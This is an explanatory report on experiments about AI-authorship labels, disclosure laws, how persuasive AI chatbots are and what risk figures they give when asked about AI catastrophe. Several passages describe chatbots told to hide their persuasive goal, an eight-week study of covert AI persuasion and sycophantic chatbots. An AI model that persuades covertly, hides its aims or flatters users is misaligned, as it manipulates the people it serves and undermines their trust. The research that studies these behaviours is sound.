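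The label also roughly cancelled out the gain in perceived accuracy from using AI. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. Labelling all of ChatGPT's versions lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points.

The second experiment, in March 2024, had 3,003 participants from the United States and Britain. Altay and Gilardi gave some of them one of three definitions of "AI-generated". The label had no significant effect when it meant that AI had improved the style of a journalist's article, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings by 0.08 points on the six-point scale, close to the 0.10-point drop among participants who received no definition. People who see an unexplained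 label therefore seem to assume that AI did everything. They may assume this less often today, since many more of them have used AI to help with their own writing.

Readers also respond to the exact word on the label. In October 2025, Merle, Schneider and Krueger showed 415 Americans a short story about a fashion trend, labelled "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated" (*Are all uses of AI created equal?*, 2026). Message credibility averaged 5.03 out of 7 for "influenced", 4.41 for "assisted" and 3.85 for "generated". The gap between the highest and lowest averages is about 20% of the scale's range, compared with the 4.1% gap between labelled and unlabelled articles in Britain.

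The design probably made this gap larger than it would be elsewhere. A footnote explained all three terms, so participants could tell how their own label compared with the others. The researchers also excluded 85 people who misremembered either the label or the type of publication, which may have removed people who overlooked the label and so couldn't react to it. Since every story had an AI label, the experiment can't show whether "influenced" would do any harm compared with no label.

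The footnote also complicates Altay and Gilardi's conclusion, because it defined "generated" as text that AI had produced and a human had then edited, yet participants still found that version the least credible. Explaining that a human was involved may therefore help less when the label uses a word that suggests full automation. A campaign group that edits an AI-written essay on AI risk might keep more of its readers' trust by calling it "AI-assisted", if that description is honest.

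The choice of word did not significantly affect how credible participants found the source. Their ratings depended more on whether the story appeared to come from Reuters, which averaged 5.21, or from a marketing company's blog, which averaged 4.61. Readers seem able to doubt one story without thinking less of its publisher, at least the first time. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that how much participants thought they knew about AI made no significant difference either, which surprised the researchers.

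### When a person signs the text

Readers who learn that AI helped with a signed text may also think less of the person who signed it. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to read several texts, including a political speech, an encyclopedia entry and a letter of thanks, and rate the author of each. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had in fact written all the texts, and the authors were fictitious.

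After learning that AI was used, participants generally thought the writers were less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The drop was largest for social and personal writing. Participants said that the writer now seemed less sincere and seemed to have made less effort, or that AI was wrong for the occasion. Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

If a campaigner signs a column that a chatbot drafted, the damage may therefore depend on the kind of column. Readers might not mind if it summarises safety test results, but they might mind a great deal if it describes her fears for her children. However, the experiment may exaggerate the drop, because asking people to rate an author again just after revealing something about the text suggests to them that their answers should change.

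Disclosure can instead increase trust when the AI is openly the one speaking. In an experiment published in 2026, a simple notice that AI was involved increased trust in chatbots but reduced trust in news. A more detailed notice slightly reduced trust in chatbots too. People who open a chatbot expect an AI, whereas people who read the news generally expect a journalist, so the notice surprises only the second group.

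### When the text is false or badly argued

A label would be very useful if it made people doubt false texts without changing their belief in true ones. Altay and Gilardi's AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. In a Chinese experiment in spring 2024, a label had the opposite of the desired effect.

The 433 participants read eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. The posts gave advice on health and food, such as how to wash food and prevent eye disease. GPT-4 wrote all of them, basing four on accurate information and four on rumours that experts had debunked. The survey randomly showed each post with or without a red notice at the top that said "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated the true posts 0.21 points less credible on a five-point scale when the notice appeared, but they rated the false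 posts more credible.

The published explanation, which relies partly on the machine heuristic, is that the notice made the false posts look objective but made the true posts seem to lack a human author's expertise and accountability. But participants did not know which posts were false, so it is hard to see why they would apply a favourable belief about machines to the false posts and an unfavourable one to the true posts.

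A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had picked true posts that people in a pretest rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Someone who becomes less sure will tend to move towards 3, the middle of the scale. That lowers the rating of a true post and raises the rating of a false one, even if the person has no particular belief about machines.

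An experiment with more convincing false posts could distinguish these explanations. If the notice makes false claims look objective, it should raise the ratings of such posts. If it makes people unsure, it should lower them. The original experiment can't settle this because it had only four false posts, all of which people already doubted. The result also may not hold outside China, where attitudes to AI are more favourable than in many Western countries. Even among the Chinese participants, the notice reduced the credibility of true posts more for those with more negative attitudes to AI.

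Nahar and Tripto's experiment on logical fallacies had a different result. Their participants, all in the United States, fell for fallacies more easily under a human label than under an AI label. Another group, which saw no label, helps to explain why. The table shows how logical each group rated the fallacious comments on news stories, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
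| --- | --- |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The AI label made readers more careful than the human label did, but no more careful than they were with no label. The human label reassured people. Those who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished the task about three minutes sooner, on average, than the others, who took about 28 minutes. The labels made little difference to how people rated comments without fallacies.

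An AI label made people more accepting of a bad text in the experiment in China, but in the United States, ratings of labelled comments were close to those of unlabelled ones. The tasks differed, which may explain some of this. A reader can find a fallacy in a comment by thinking about it, and Nahar and Tripto had given everyone a short introduction to fallacies beforehand. Most people can't tell from a short post whether a food causes cancer, so they have more reason to rely on a label. Forecasts about AI are more like the health posts, because they are also hard to judge from the text alone.

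The American results also show that the size of a credibility penalty depends on what researchers compare the AI label with. Fallacious comments with an AI label scored 0.82 points lower than those with a human label (2.53 versus 3.35), but 0.13 points higher than those with no label. Kim and colleagues pooled comparisons between AI and human labels, whereas Wang and colleagues compared an AI label with no label, so their penalties measure different things.

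Altay and Gilardi thought that people assume an unlabelled headline is human-written. If so, comparing AI-labelled text with unlabelled text should give about the same result as comparing it with text labelled as human-written, and in 2023 it seemed to. But in January 2026, Nahar and Tripto's participants treated unlabelled comments differently from those labelled as human-written. Perhaps people now suspect that AI could have written almost anything they read online. They would then learn little from an AI label and more from good evidence that a person wrote the text.

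### What the law requires

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose that the text is artificial if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This would normally include an essay about the dangers of AI. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

AI-written text is exempt from labelling if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that checks an AI-written column on AI risk and takes responsibility for it doesn't have to label it, but a website that publishes hundreds of such columns unread must label them. If publishers make full use of the exemption, the label will mostly appear on text that nobody checked, which is close to what Altay and Gilardi's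 participants already assumed it meant. Publishers who label checked text anyway, to be open with their readers, may lose credibility because readers assume that nobody checked it.

China's rules, issued in March 2025 and effective from 1 September 2025, go further. AI services must add a visible label to the text they generate and a hidden one to the file's metadata, and users who post AI-generated content must declare it. The rules have no general exemption for text that an editor has checked. A service may supply text without the visible label if a user asks, but it must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep records for at least six months.

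Chinese platforms also have to look for undeclared AI-generated posts and mark them as suspected AI content. The red notice in the Weibo experiment closely resembled these labels. If its effect on false posts holds up in larger tests, the platforms' notices could make some rumours more believable.

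## Does knowing that AI is the author make a message less persuasive?

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument usually makes little difference to how much it changes people's minds. In a study by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, British readers thought an article slightly less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label did not significantly change their support for the policy. Experiments on conversations with chatbots have had more mixed results. People have been much harder to persuade after also learning what the AI was trying to do.

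These experiments cover subjects such as basic income, college sport and COVID-19, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings on AI risk.

### One text under three labels

The most direct test with written arguments is an experiment that Gallegos and colleagues ran in July 2024. They asked GPT-4o for arguments of about 100 words, each with two expert sources and a quotation. For example, the text on paying college athletes gave the yearly revenue of college sports and quoted a television analyst. One group saw a label naming "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" as the author, another saw a label naming "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", and a third saw no label. Participants picked a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to choose which AI model or expert they would hear from, but the text was the same whatever they picked.

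Gallegos and colleagues report similar averages for the three groups on scales from 0 to 100, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

| | AI label | Human label | No label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in support for the policy | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 |
| Accuracy rating | 63.49 | 64.75 | 63.86 |
| Willingness to share | 43.93 | 45.66 | 45.61 |

The gap in persuasion between the AI and human labels is 1.29 points in the raw averages and 1.04 points after adjusting for the topic and people's prior support for the policy. The interval around the adjusted figure includes penalties as large as 2.89 points, about 30% of the average rise in support. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that an AI label reduces a text's effect by that much compared with an expert's name.

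Gallegos and colleagues had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three points. For the same chance of detecting a true difference of 1.04 points, they would have needed about 3,400 readers per label, but they had about 530.

They also repeated the analysis without the 86 people who hadn't believed their label. The gap grew to 1.82 points, with an interval from 3.74 points less for the AI to 0.10 points more (p = 0.063, just missing the usual threshold of 0.05). A label can hardly affect someone who doesn't believe it, but excluding these people could widen the gap even if the labels did nothing, because 57 of them came from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. People who suspect that an "expert" is really an AI may be sceptical readers in general, who are hard to persuade whatever the label. Similar readers in the AI-label group had no reason to doubt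 that an AI wrote the text, so they stayed in the analysis.

Older participants were the only subgroup with a significant difference. Their views moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the interval is wide, from 0.46 to 5.80 points, and the researchers looked at several subgroups.

### What a labelling law would change

The comparison between an AI and a human expert matters to an organisation deciding whose name to put on a text. It matters less to lawmakers, because a labelling law determines whether readers of an AI-written text see a label. It doesn't add "written by a policy expert" to human-written text.

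On that comparison, the AI-labelled text did 0.11 points better, with an interval from 1.73 points worse to 1.96 points better. The largest penalty in that range is about 18% of the text's average effect. The difference was probably small partly because most readers of the unlabelled text either thought an AI had written it or weren't sure. For them, an AI label would have confirmed their suspicion or resolved their uncertainty.

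The word "expert" makes the result harder to apply to real AI labels, which say something like "AI-generated" and aren't legally required to call the AI an expert. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that "expert" may have raised readers' opinion of the source about as much as "AI" lowered it, in which case a plain label might make a message less persuasive. The British label is evidence against this, because it said only that ChatGPT had generated the report and still had no significant effect on support for basic income. But that result covers only one topic, and an experiment that varied "expert" and "AI" separately would be a better test.

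### When the AI can answer back

A chatbot can respond to what a person believes, which may give the person more reason to think about who is speaking. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether DebunkBot's persuasiveness depended on people knowing it was an AI. Their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, then discussed it for two rounds with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" labels.

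However, the researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The contrast between the groups was therefore weaker than it sounds, although excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favoured a model with no effect of the label or the chatbot's writing style by more than 500,000 to 1. That figure overstates the evidence about the label, because the simpler model left out six terms at once, covering the label, the style and all their interactions with each other and with the type of belief. If the six terms contributed equally, the odds would be about 9 to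 1 against each, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

A later experiment that used much the same method did find a persuasion penalty. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American participants with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants talked with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds about a conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. A comparison group instead talked with the AI about the fire service.

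Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. After adjustment, the difference was 5.88 points (interval 2.58 to 9.17).

Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, partly because of the machine heuristic and partly because they thought people would have less to lose by admitting to an AI that they were wrong. But participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. Within the AI group, people who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic did change their minds more. The researchers asked about that belief after the conversation, though, so some people may have thought well of the AI because it had just convinced them.

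The size of the penalty is less certain than its existence. The researchers replaced 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. If those 87 had moved by 7 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would lower the human-label average to about 11 points and the gap to about 4. If they had not moved at all, the gap would be less than 2 points.

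Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two experiments disagreed because people care more about their health than about, say, the assassination of President Kennedy, and because people have become warier of chatbots. They draw on Lee's theory to argue that people who care about a question treat the source's identity as one more piece of evidence. The choice of human partner may matter too, since a student or a trainee has no obvious stake in a dispute about vaccines. An experiment that covered both kinds of topic in the same month, with the same human partners, would test the first explanation separately from the other two. Ballot's result isn't the only one of its kind. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper by Goel and others in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when readers thought they came from a human expert.

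Both experiments had to deceive people to create the human group. Ordinary chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, and the law requires a notice telling them so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice in the last week of July 2026, just before the European Union's rule for chatbots took effect. Their 1,500 British participants chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it.

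Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant difference, and they also ran an equivalence test. Before collecting the data, they set 3.7 points as the smallest difference they would treat as meaningful. The plausible range ran from about 2 points less to 2 points more, wholly inside that limit. This is positive evidence that any effect of the notice is small.

The notice made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to one, and almost 30% of those who saw no notice remembered seeing a notice.

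### Knowing what the AI is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group a version of the notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts and evidence, and the order to keep its goal hidden. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others. These participants argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. Unlike people who saw only the AI notice, they also thought worse of the campaign and favoured tougher penalties for it.

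People who see an AI notice learn that a machine is speaking. The longer card discloses that people with a goal are speaking through the machine, so it changes readers' source orientation as well as their knowledge. It also reveals that the campaign had told its chatbot to conceal its purpose, which reflects badly on the campaign. The experiment can't show how much of the lost persuasion was due to the goal and how much to the concealment. A group campaigning for stricter AI laws might lose less persuasion if it told its chatbot to be open about its aims and then published those instructions.

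Warnings about political bias can similarly make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment, run around the turn of 2026, in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT. Each participant disagreed with most academic economists on the topic. Some first read a message about possible bias in such models, and the strongest message reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). People who read that message also rated the chatbot as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less, by 0.10 standard deviations.

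Not every warning has this effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with whoever is asking. A basic notice that it was an AI changed none of the ratings. Notices that warned of sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did not reduce its influence.

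This is one of the clearest cases of a credibility penalty without a persuasion penalty, possibly because the sycophantic chatbot told people they were right instead of trying to change their views. Someone who distrusts a campaign's chatbot can simply keep their present view. Resisting a sycophantic chatbot would mean doubting themselves, and learning that it flatters everyone may not be enough to make them do that. The warnings also changed people's perceptions less than the card about the campaign, which raised awareness of a persuasion attempt by about half a standard deviation.

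*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which hidden persuasion was very weak in daily use, which is surprising if revealing the goal halves the effect. The researchers assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another was unmodified, and some of its users later had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

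People in the open condition spent a whole conversation on the policy, while the secret persuader had to wait for an opening, which people who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may rarely give it. The tenfold difference in persuasion therefore can't be attributed to openness alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is a better test of what secrecy adds, because all participants discussed the policy, whether or not they knew the AI's goal. Velez and colleagues instead measured what a secret persuader can achieve when people choose the subject. A chatbot that slipped warnings about AI into ordinary conversations would also have to wait for an opening.

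### Why a small loss of credibility may not show up

A rough calculation partly explains how people can trust a text less and be just as persuaded by it. The British label lowered perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale, or 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Average accuracy ratings in the Gallegos experiment were about 64. If a text's persuasive effect is proportional to how accurate readers think it is, a drop from 64 to 60 should reduce that effect by about 6%. The average rise in support was 9.74 points, so the expected reduction is about 0.6 points.

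No experiment described so far could detect a penalty of that size. The margin of error in the Gallegos experiment was about 1.8 points, and reducing it enough would take roughly 10,000 readers for each label. So when researchers find a small credibility penalty and no persuasion penalty, there may still be a persuasion penalty too small for them to detect. The proportional rule is only an assumption, but larger losses of credibility seem to come with losses of persuasion, because Ballot and colleagues' participants rated the AI about half a standard deviation less neutral than the human and also changed their minds much less.

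The Gallegos result is even less puzzling, because the AI label hardly lowered accuracy ratings. Text labelled as AI-written scored 0.37 points below unlabelled text and 1.26 points below text labelled as human-written. Participants showed little sign of distrust, although the experiment is often cited as evidence that people distrust AI-written text and are persuaded by it anyway.

Attitude scales can detect the effect of information about a source when that information is important enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the one Gallegos and colleagues used, and found a difference of nearly 7 points when they revealed the chatbot's instructions. Gallegos and colleagues' measure may have been less sensitive because they reminded participants of their earlier answer when asking the question again, which might have encouraged everyone to move by a similar,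 respectable amount.

Some studies reporting a loss of persuasiveness didn't measure attitude change. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the human was an expert. These judgements are opinions about the arguments, so they are closer to credibility ratings than to measures of attitude change. The survey also describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

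### What the text contains

Gallegos and colleagues' explanation is that an argument built on evidence persuades people regardless of who wrote it. If a text gives the revenue of college sports, for example, readers can use that figure to form an opinion about athletes' pay whether the author is an economist or an AI.

The best evidence on what makes AI persuasive comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human who argued for a policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to research them. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than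 the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also didn't ask participants to guess, because many took part several times and the question might have influenced their later conversations. The results therefore concern what AI systems write and don't show what effect an AI label would have had. Many participants probably suspected when their partner was an AI, since it sent replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

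That difference in volume seems to explain the AI's advantage. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the debaters were after extra coaching. The restriction cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human speakers. People also rated the restricted AI as more human than the unrestricted one, by 7.5 points out of 100, yet it persuaded them less. Any benefit from seeming more human was therefore too small to make up for the lost claims.

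Differences between AI systems support the same conclusion. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven they tested and xAI's Grok the least. A general attitude to AI can't explain this difference, because all seven are AI.

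However, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong. In an earlier British study of chatbots and political opinion, which involved nearly half a million claims, the arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*. So if an information-dense text stays persuasive when labeled as AI-written, it may do so even when much of it is false.

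To test this explanation properly, researchers would need to vary both the label and the quality of the argument. Ji and Zhang came close in three studies of messages that corrected health misinformation. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, labeling a message as AI-written made it less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss. All four texts in the Gallegos experiment cited outside sources and quoted an expert, and three gave statistics, so they were the kind of text that a label should harm least.

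Gallegos and colleagues may also have got their result because they chose policies on which participants had no firm views. Participants may have been so easy to persuade that the source hardly mattered, or they may not have cared enough to think about it. But weak opinions can't be the full explanation, because Boissin and colleagues found no penalty among people who were fairly confident in their conspiracy theories. Ballot's participants held similar beliefs and did respond to the source, but they also had a personal stake in the subject, which may matter more than how firm their views were. People who fear losing their job to AI, or who work in the industry, might likewise pay more attention to who is warning them.

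### Messages that depend on their author

Labeling content as AI-generated has a larger effect on images than on arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which people saw social media posts with AI-generated images. A label reduced belief in what the image implied by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

The difference makes sense because images and arguments offer different kinds of evidence. People take a photograph of a flooded street as evidence of a flood because they assume a camera was there. If they learn that an AI made the image, they lose that reason to believe it. An argument that cites a published statistic doesn't depend on its author in this way, because the statistic is equally reliable whoever cites it.

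Personal testimony is more like the photograph. If an essay says its author spent five years testing AI models and became steadily more frightened, a reader who learns that an AI wrote it loses that evidence, because nobody spent those years or felt that fear. Forecasts fall somewhere between personal testimony and an argument from published statistics. A reader can assess the reasons given for a forecast, but a bare statement that catastrophe is likely within ten years is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever makes it. An AI label would therefore probably weaken testimony more than argument. None of these experiments compared the two under an AI label, but the prediction would be inexpensive to test.

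### Whether people stay to listen, and what they do next

Nearly all of this research measures how much a message changes people's views once they have read it. Outside an experiment, people can ignore the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to chat for at least two rounds, and note that real people could leave sooner or never start. If a label drove away a fifth of an essay's readers and had no effect on the rest, the essay would lose a fifth of its total influence, but an experiment that required everyone to read it would show no loss. There are small signs of such an effect. The British label made readers slightly less interested in learning more about basic income, and labels on AI images made people a little less willing to share them.

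Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that strong results in studies have not translated into persuasion in the real world. The results of Velez and colleagues support this and suggest that getting people's attention is much harder than changing their minds once they are paying attention. A label could therefore matter more when someone decides whether to click than when they weigh the argument.

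Attitudes can also differ from actions. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that these effects can be unrelated to effects on attitudes, and that conversations packed with information do less to make people act. Their own AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, again without anyone telling the donors who was asking. Someone who accepts an AI's argument for stricter safety tests might still be reluctant to sign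 a petition that an AI wrote, and a question about policy support would not reveal that reluctance.

Most of the persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Psychologists have sometimes found that people forget the source of a message before they forget its content. If that happens with AI labels, a label that worked at first might stop working. The follow-up can't test this because its participants never knew the source.

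## What do chatbots say when asked about the dangers of AI?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers decided what the AI would argue, but someone who asks a chatbot about the dangers of AI gets the model's usual answer. If they ask for a number, they will probably get a risk of about 10%. If they ask an open question, the few published examples suggest they will get a list of scenarios, often with a reminder that experts disagree.

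### A survey of 241 models

The most systematic evidence on the probability chatbots give for an AI catastrophe comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

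Each model also had to give a 90% confidence range for the true probability, choose the most likely cause from a list of four, and justify its answer in at most 150 words. The models couldn't search the web and had no system prompt, the background instructions that a company normally gives its chatbot before a conversation starts.

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Kauk queried every model at each of its reasoning settings and repeated every query five times, all on 6 November 2026. That made 3,330 requests, which cost about $35 in total, and 97% of them produced a usable answer. (Claude Opus 5.5 helped with the coding, analysis and writing.)

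The table compares the models, at their default settings, with the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Whether the models gave higher estimates than the researchers depends on which average we use. The median model's estimate was twice the median researcher's, but the researchers' mean was higher because some of them gave very high probabilities. The difference in spread is much clearer, with the researchers' answers varying five times as much as the models'.

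Part of that difference arises because each researcher answered once, while each model's figure is an average of five answers, which smooths out random variation. Kauk reports that about 54% of the variance in single answers came from stable differences between models and settings, and the rest from variation between runs. If the same proportion holds at the default settings, single answers would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, and the researchers' answers would vary about four times as much as the models' answers, instead of five times. A student who asks the same chatbot twice could easily get 8% the first time and 13% the second.

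The researchers also answered three years before the models did, and their views may have changed since. But only a very large change would bring their spread of 0% to 70% close to the models' range.

### Why models agree when researchers do not

Suppose 241 people who have read the same statistics each estimate the average height of adults in their country. Their estimates will probably fall within a few centimetres of each other, even though individual heights differ by far more. The agreement shows that they relied on similar information, not that most adults are the same height.

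A researcher who answers the survey gives one person's opinion, whereas a language model has learned from text by many people, including some who think the risk is negligible and some who think catastrophe is likely. When asked for a single best estimate, a model may give a figure near the middle of the estimates in that text. If 241 models trained on similar text all do this, their answers will be close together even if the people who wrote the text disagree widely.

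Kauk thinks something like this is plausible, and that developers' later training also shaped the answers. The models mentioned sources such as surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of the explanations. The share of answers that drew on such sources may be higher, because Kauk didn't analyse the reasoning the models produced before answering. Published figures near 10% are also easy to find. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates from well-known people, several of them between 10% and 20%, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls such numbers a wild guess.

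A model's answer can move towards a published figure, as happened in an informal poll by the AI vendor Opper. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models voted on the chance that AI will end humanity and could change their votes after seeing each other's arguments. A Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, moved from 25% to 10%. Its stated reasons were that other models had cited expert surveys and that Claude had argued that some people would survive even a very severe disaster. One vote can't show which reason mattered, if either did, since a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer.

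Agreement between models has grown over time. In Kauk's survey, estimates from the half of the models released before 5 March 2026 had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 3.4 points for the newer half. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more of their training data, including published estimates, or that developers now train them in more similar ways. Newer models may also have learned from text written by older models, which would tend to reinforce the older models' estimates.

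The 241 models also include about seven per developer, many of them versions of the same product, so they are far from 241 separate opinions. Anyone who checks a chatbot's estimate by asking two or three others will probably get similar figures and may conclude that the matter is fairly settled, but people still disagree about it. Kauk cites a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, differed by roughly a factor of ten.

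### Price, release date and reasoning

More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk reports that for every tenfold increase in price, the odds that a model gave for catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.29 (the odds ratio, with an interval of 1.16 to 1.43). At that rate, an estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would rise to about 12.5%. Across the whole price range, a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) to 13.2% at $16.

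The link between higher prices and higher risk estimates does not show that smarter models give higher estimates. More expensive models do tend to be more capable, but price also reflects running costs, the company's profit margin and competition. An old model may stay expensive after a better one has come out at a lower price. Large, expensive models might also retain more of the specialist writing on AI risk, whose authors may well give higher estimates than other people do. In that case their estimates would be higher because of their training text, even if they were no better at judging the risk.

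Release date offers a rough check on whether capability raised the estimates. Kauk's analysis compares newer and older models at the same price, and the newer model is usually more capable. If capability raised the estimates, newer models should have given higher ones. The odds rose by a factor of only 1.06 per year, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.22, so there may have been no increase. But the top of that interval would mean a 22% increase in the odds each year, which is not much less than the effect of a tenfold increase in price, so the data can't rule out an effect of capability. Using scores on standard tests of ability instead of price would be a better way to look for one.

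The comparison between reasoning settings is cleaner in one respect, because it compares each model with itself. Of the 241 models, 168 answered at two or more levels of reasoning. More reasoning hardly changed their estimates, but it raised the top of their ranges. Compared with the medium setting, the top was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

We would expect roughly this if models recall a familiar figure and then use the extra reasoning to think of ways the truth might be worse. Kauk raises another possibility, that capable models are starting to draw on some knowledge of what they can do. The higher estimates from expensive models and the wider ranges from newer ones would fit that idea, but Kauk says neither result shows it. One test would be to keep published estimates out of a model's training data and see whether it still answers 10%.

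Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, with odds about 1.25 times as high. That difference may be due to chance, because a joint test comparing estimates across American, Chinese and other developers was not significant (p = 0.069).

### Which danger the models name

The models in Kauk's study had to pick one main cause of the catastrophe, assuming it happened. "Rogue AI", meaning loss of control over systems far more intelligent than humans, accounted for 88% of the answers. Another 10% named an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or armies to use unsafe AI or hand over control to it. Accidents and poor safety practices at organisations made up 1% of the answers, and almost none named deliberate misuse by people.

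Two months earlier, a test by the news site Business Insider had seemed to find the reverse. *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (roughly, "Asked how AI could destroy humanity, AI ranks killer robots last"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes the test. Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok how AI might cause human extinction. The chatbots had to rank the scenarios by likelihood and explain how each could unfold, why experts find some more credible than others, and what might prevent them.

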